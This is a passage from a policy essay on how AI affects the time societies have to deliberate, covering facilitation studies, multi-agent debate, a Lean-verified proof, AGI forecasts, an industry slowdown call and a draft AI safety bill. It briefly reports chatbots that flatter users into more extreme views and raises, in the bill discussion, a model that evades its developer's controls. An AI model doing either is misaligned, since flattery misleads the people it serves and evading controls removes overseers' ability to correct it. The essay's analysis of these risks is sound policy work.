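The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a hidden-profile task, where members have to pool what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose whom to hire. With an AI facilitator, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. The facilitator had no access to the correct answer or the candidates' ratings, so it could not have simply told the groups whom to choose.

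The improvement is large but uncertain. The percentages would fit 15 and 26 successful groups out of 46 each, and if those are the counts, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 44 percentage points. In earlier studies, AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably make them more accurate. Facilitators may need to help people use information as well as share it.

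Participants' satisfaction might not show whether AI helps groups reach correct decisions in less time. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups that divided money among charities reported the same average satisfaction with and without an AI facilitator. Researchers could test whether AI can make up for a short deadline by giving groups with an AI facilitator half as much time as groups without one and comparing how often each gets the right answer.

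### When AI agents argue among themselves

A government short on time might have AI agents debate a question in minutes instead of asking citizens to deliberate. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, studied groups of agents that first answered questions separately and then exchanged messages over several rounds. In some groups the most competent agents had the most influence, and in others the least competent did. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the agents interacted.

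| Agents with the most influence | School mathematics | Academic questions in many subjects | Graduate-level science | Simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most competent | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| Chosen without regard to competence | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| The least competent | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Agreement was a poor sign of success. Groups led by their least competent agents lost the most accuracy and also came closest to agreement, keeping 15% of their initial diversity of answers, compared with 42% in groups led by their most competent agents.

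Das and Roy traced the errors partly to status. Agents usually accepted strong, correct evidence whoever presented it, but they gave weak or incorrect evidence more weight when it came from a high-status agent. Adding a rule to limit changes of mind when the evidence conflicted with the source's influence reduced this problem but did not remove it.

The researchers could give influence to competent agents because the test questions had known answers. In a new emergency, nobody has a record of which agents are good at that kind of question. A confident agent with a good record in mathematics might then lead the others to a bad water policy.

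### Checking a proof in a day

Speed is much less dangerous when people can check an answer quickly. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one in which every step has been checked against the basic rules of logic, in practice by a computer.

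The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several programs had checked it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker accepted the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

The check was quick partly because experts had done the slow work of vetting the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released the proof. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people must judge whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A recent formal proof about finite simple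 groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in mid-November Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the crucial ones.

Policy questions rarely have an agreed statement of this kind. Whether the town should build the reservoir depends on how residents value the village in the valley, and they may never agree on that. It also depends on facts that logic cannot supply. A computer can verify that the reservoir will be full by spring if enough rain falls, but it can't verify that enough rain will fall. Even after the spring, nobody will have observed what would have happened if the town had rationed water instead.

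Some parts of a policy argument are still easy to check. An AI tool could have compared Surgisphere's count of Australian deaths with the official figure within minutes, or traced the Scottish government's claim about masks through its references. Such checks would help officials catch errors before a deadline. They are less conclusive than a formal proof, because the tool can misread a source and the source can be wrong.

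### When everyone asks the same model

Suppose forty members of the town's panel ask the same AI model how much water leaking pipes lose, and it gives them all half the true figure. Their errors are then correlated, like those of the engineers who repeated a single source. Without the model, their guesses might have been worse on average, but wrong in different directions. A model more accurate than any one member can therefore make their majority less accurate. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that people often treat related sources as independent and become overconfident as a result.

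AI models can also flatter people by confirming what they already believe. Enríquez and colleagues report that such chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people noticed bias only in chatbots that disagreed with them. A flattering model may make a panel more divided, whereas a model that gives everyone the same wrong answer may lead them to agree on it. The second problem is probably harder to notice, because disagreement gives people a reason to check.

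Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements from the Habermas Machine explained changes of opinion in their virtual assembly, and found no evidence that they did. That is reassuring about political slant, but the test compared the statements with the group's own opinions, so it could not detect a factual error that appeared in both.

The Lean community deals with a similar risk by running proofs through several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in another (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A panel could consult several AI models, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. In Das and Roy's experiments, mixing different models changed accuracy by at most one percentage point when the group was otherwise kept the same.

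Panel members could keep their errors more independent by writing down their own estimates before they consult a model. A few could investigate without AI. Somebody should also check the model's most important claims against a source outside the model, such as the water company's meter readings, even if getting the readings takes longer than all the AI's work.

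## Decisions about AI made against a deadline

AI can shorten some steps of deliberation, but it may also create more decisions and bring their deadlines closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that this could leave people too little time to think about some of the most important choices they will ever make. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI that can do the work of human researchers may compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.
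2. Human institutions suit slower change, and cannot speed up to match.
3. Some of the choices that arise in that decade will be hard to reverse.
4. So people will not have time for long deliberation, or for trial and error, when they make those choices.

The first step rests on AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of skill grows about 25-fold a year, because computing capacity for running them grows 2.5-fold and their efficiency tenfold. If AI research effort equalled the human total and kept growing 25-fold a year, the combined effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. Discoveries would grow more slowly than effort, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development,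 to lag behind mathematics and computer science.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger with a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 takes only ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. If people had also thought and met ten times faster, they would have made the same decisions. The trouble comes from speeding up technology but not people, as if everyone in the original century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

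Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is a participant's recollection, but it is plausible, because several of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike and the president settled on a naval blockade after days of argument. They argued in secret, so the crisis supports longer deliberation but provides little evidence about whether the public has to take part.

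### How soon the pressure might come

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between new methods, the products firms build with them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but at most 3.5% of working hours involved using it.

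Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

Slow adoption would give institutions time to adjust to AI's effects on jobs and hospitals. It gives much less protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in 2026. An attacker can do harm without first retraining a workforce. A government's deadline may therefore depend on the fastest dangerous use of AI rather than the average speed of adoption.

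Recent events fit parts of both accounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that mathematics would speed up more than experimental science. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared 20 months later, and the Lean community certified it as correct in November 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor would call the proof an advance in methods, and it doesn't shorten clinical trials.

Forecasts differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most members of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it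 happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

Multiplying the figures gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. A town that thought it had the same chance of running out of water by then would repair its pipes well before 2050. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also doesn't require AI to meet the survey's definition, because AI could speed up research long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant.

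The experts may have been too cautious about the near future. During the survey, a new model doubled the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, from 1.5 hours to 3.1. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, yet the median expert gave only an even chance of that by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that such tests cover work that is easy to score.

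Sentinel, a small forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, has a median forecast of 2031 for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That is 19 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's date, even though Sentinel's milestone is harder, so different definitions can't explain the gap. The forecast evidently depends a great deal on who makes it, and nobody yet knows which group is better at this kind of question.

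### What ordinary institutions can correct

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because institutions can act quickly when their members are frightened. The British Parliament, for example, passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. But institutions are slow to notice and correct their mistakes, as the history of American surveillance law shows.

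The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are more confident. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for a future transformed by AI. They argue that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, so long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. This ability matters more when nobody can predict which policies will work. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states.

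The comparison also shows how long such a response can take. Britain had water-powered cotton mills in the 1770s but did not introduce state old-age pensions until 1908. If AI compressed a century of change into a decade, a government elected for four years would govern through 40 years' worth of change before voters could remove it. Goldstein and Salib show why error correction would be valuable in such a period, but they don't show that elections could provide it in time.

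Goldstein and Salib have a better reply to the claim that early choices will be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry, for example, that whoever first claims resources in space will keep them. Goldstein and Salib answer that first owners often lose their position through trade and competition, and that governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They also examine an argument that AI could lock in one set of values forever, which assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and divided powers help to prevent one from arising.

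This narrows the danger but doesn't remove it. A democracy can repeal a bad rule about how civil servants use AI, but it can't vote out a group that has used AI to take control of the army, which is one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's main fears. It also can't recall a model once anyone has been free to download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Choices like these most need careful deliberation beforehand, while many other decisions about AI can safely be provisional.

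Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a society could stop to think for as long as it liked. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, before humanity does anything irreversible. An economy growing at 3% a year would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years, so people would have to prevent ordinary growth to keep the world from changing while they reflected. A superintelligent AI might do the reflecting in an hour, but a government would then have to either impose its conclusions or let people debate them at human speed.

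Even if the first three steps of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument are right, they imply only that deliberation will be short once rapid change begins. People can still deliberate beforehand, which is largely what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. They add that some agreements are easier to reach early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% share of the benefits of superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. Waiting for better information usually improves a decision, but here it could make agreement impossible, because one side would learn that it no longer needed a deal.

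### Whether anyone can move the deadline

Rivalry between companies and between countries sets many of the deadlines for AI. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed a way to stop rivalry from cutting deliberation short. Suppose Alice and Bob are competitors who also need time to work out what they want. They could agree to pause their competition, but each would have to give up anything that might bring a later advantage, including economic growth. Christiano instead suggests that each delegate the competing to an AI system, which earns money and keeps its owner safe, while Alice and Bob deliberate for as long as they need. Once they decide what they want, they use what their systems have gained to pursue it.

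This works only if each AI system reliably serves its owner and is strong enough to protect her. She also needs protection from manipulation, and Christiano admits he has no clean solution, because people learn from one another through the same conversations in which they manipulate one another. Wei Dai, a critic of the proposal, suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely because competition rewarded them, and that they might decay without it. Christiano guessed that we would lose about 20% of the future's potential value to failures of deliberation, and Dai guessed more than half. Neither had data to support a particular number.

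Christiano's proposal also suits some questions much better than others. Suppose two towns share a river. Each could let its engineers defend its share while residents debate whether to use the water for farms or houses. But if the debate is about whether to install pumps that might ruin the river, the residents can't take their time while their engineers install the pumps. Decisions about whether to train or release a dangerous model are like the decision about the pumps, so rivals have to slow down together to gain time for them.

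On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

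Six days later, four people who pay for AI services sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because consumers then get less for their money. They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

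A company that slows down by itself may fall behind. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation.

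The plaintiffs still have a point about who should decide. If four companies set the pace of AI in private, they also decide how much time everyone else has to debate it. A law could slow all of them at once, and the public could contest and change it. But passing one takes time, and Amodei's warning allowed only six months.

### How long real decisions have taken

| Decision | Began | Ended | Time taken |
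|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 | Autumn 2022 | March 2023 | About six months |
| Safety testing of OpenAI's o3, for some testers | April 2025 | April 2025 | Less than a week |
| California's law on the most advanced AI models | February 2024 (first bill) | September 2025 | 20 months |
| European Union's AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI | February 2024 | April 2024 | Three weekends over two months |
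| Taiwanese assembly on fraudulent online advertising, and the law that followed | March 2024 | July 2024 | Under four months |

The Financial Times reported the short deadline for o3's testers in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. In effect, the company claimed that faster testing had made up for having less time. That is plausible for existing tests, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight, but less plausible for dangers that nobody has thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

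The European law shows what can go wrong when a debate is slow. The European Commission proposed it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft largely sorted AI systems by intended use. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. If they had finished in a year, the law would have missed the most important development in the field, although they could also have amended it sooner.

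California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and appointed a group of experts. The group published a draft report, took public comments and finished in June 2025. The state then adopted a narrower law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The extra year produced evidence and criticism that legislators could use. Nobody yet knows whether it led to a better law, because the vetoed bill never took effect.

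Public assemblies on AI have been faster than legislatures, but their timing has varied. The Belgian panel of 60 people chosen by lot, which advised on Europe's future strategy, first met after negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act. In Taiwan, the digital ministry texted 200,000 random numbers and selected about 450 people to spend a day discussing online what to do about advertisements that used AI-generated fakes of well-known people to commit fraud. The legislature passed a law against online fraud less than four months later. The question was narrow, almost nobody defends fraud, and the ministry was ready to act. An assembly on whether to delay a powerful new model would have none of those advantages.

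### Blocking a model only when harm is imminent

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide.

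Brandeis used imminence to protect speech, reasoning that a distant danger leaves time to answer the speaker. With an AI model, the government may lose its chance to prevent the harm long before the harm arrives. Suppose evaluators find in March that a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Making it would take eight months, and the company plans to publish the model's weights in April. In March a judge might well say that an attack eight months away is not imminent. By November it would be, but people all over the world would have copies of the model, and it would be too late for government action to help.

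A judge might avoid this result by reading "imminent risk" to mean that the risk, rather than the attack, is about to begin. The risk would then be imminent in March, because publication would create it. A bill could state this meaning explicitly. The problem is also smaller if the company keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, because it can then withdraw the model when an attack is close. But withdrawing the model fails if the danger is that it evades its developer's controls, a risk the draft covers along with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

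The draft drew angry criticism. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic agreed to revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

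There are good reasons to demand strong evidence before a government blocks a technology. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan think precautionary bans need a stronger justification than other rules because they burden people who have done no harm. Requiring that the harm be imminent would probably have prevented the mistaken restrictions on encryption.

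A law can demand strong evidence without asking how soon the harm will come. Suppose that delaying a release by a month would cost $50 million, and that the feared attack would do $1 billion of damage. Ignoring deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than five percentage points, whether the attack would come next week or next year. The delay helps only if someone can use the month, for instance to repair the software that attackers would exploit, and a judge could ask the government to show that. Officials could exaggerate the probability, however, and nobody has a long record of such attacks to check it against.

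The draft also sets a deadline for evaluators, who would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This speeds up the warning but doesn't guarantee enough time for the assessment. The draft would let AI companies pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again may still prefer not to find a problem the week before a release.

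### Deciding some things beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of very rapid progress, such as AI automating half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. The RECOVERY trial in medicine offers some support for this idea. Its oversight committee could stop a comparison early because the investigators had decided beforehand what to measure. But deaths are easy to count, and there is no agreed way to count automated labour. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, so the trigger has been met if labour means writing code, but perhaps not if it includes choosing which experiments to run. The committee was also independent of anyone who profited from the drugs, whereas the AI companies hold the data and would have a reason to choose the measure that suited them.

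A trigger also needs a consequence that somebody will carry out. Britain had debated emergency rules at length before the pandemic, but its government chose different ones when the pandemic came. A law that automatically required outside testing once a company crossed the threshold would be harder to ignore than a promise to hold talks.

Legislators could instead act early and set a date for reviewing what they did. The record of Section 215 suggests that such reviews achieve little unless someone independent has been collecting evidence and can publish it. For AI, the length of the interval is also a problem. Two years was a reasonable life for the Coronavirus Act, but if AI compressed a century of change into a decade, two years would contain twenty years' worth. Expiry dates also work best when letting a power lapse restores the previous situation. Investigators whose surveillance power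 expires have to stop using it, but once a model's weights have been published, ending the permission to publish them does not make them private again. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions to run a model on a company's own computers much better than permissions to publish its weights.

Staged release is meant to gather evidence before a decision becomes irreversible. A developer gives a model to a small group and watches what happens before widening access. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way over about nine months in 2019. A small trial can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If one user in 100,000 would attempt an attack, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. Developers usually choose early users they trust, which makes the chance even smaller.

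Staged release can still give defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions on advanced AI gain a few months at most, because rivals and freely available models soon catch up. They would put the effort into resilience instead, such as finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Resilience also makes it less important to get the original decision right. In the drought example, the council could reasonably act on its first report once the loss from a mistake fell from 100 to 20. The comparison doesn't hold for a disaster nobody could recover from, and resilience needs the patient, coordinated lawmaking that Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American government does badly.

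A standing panel of citizens could help with questions of value, such as how large a chance of disaster would justify delaying a useful medical model by a month. Toronto's planning panel shows that residents can learn a subject and then advise on it repeatedly, and AI mediation might let a panel consult many more people in an evening. But a planning panel can visit the site and read the plans, whereas a panel on AI would need access to test results that companies treat as secret and governments may consider dangerous to publish. What its members learned in their first year could also be out of date by the second.

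The British group that discussed contact tracing found a partial answer by setting conditions for trusting any such app, and those conditions outlasted the app. A panel on AI could do the same before a particular model is ready, for instance by requiring independent tests and a working way to withdraw the model. Engineers could then check within days whether a new model met the conditions. However, an app that people distrust fails because they won't install it, whereas a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it, including people in countries not represented on the panel.
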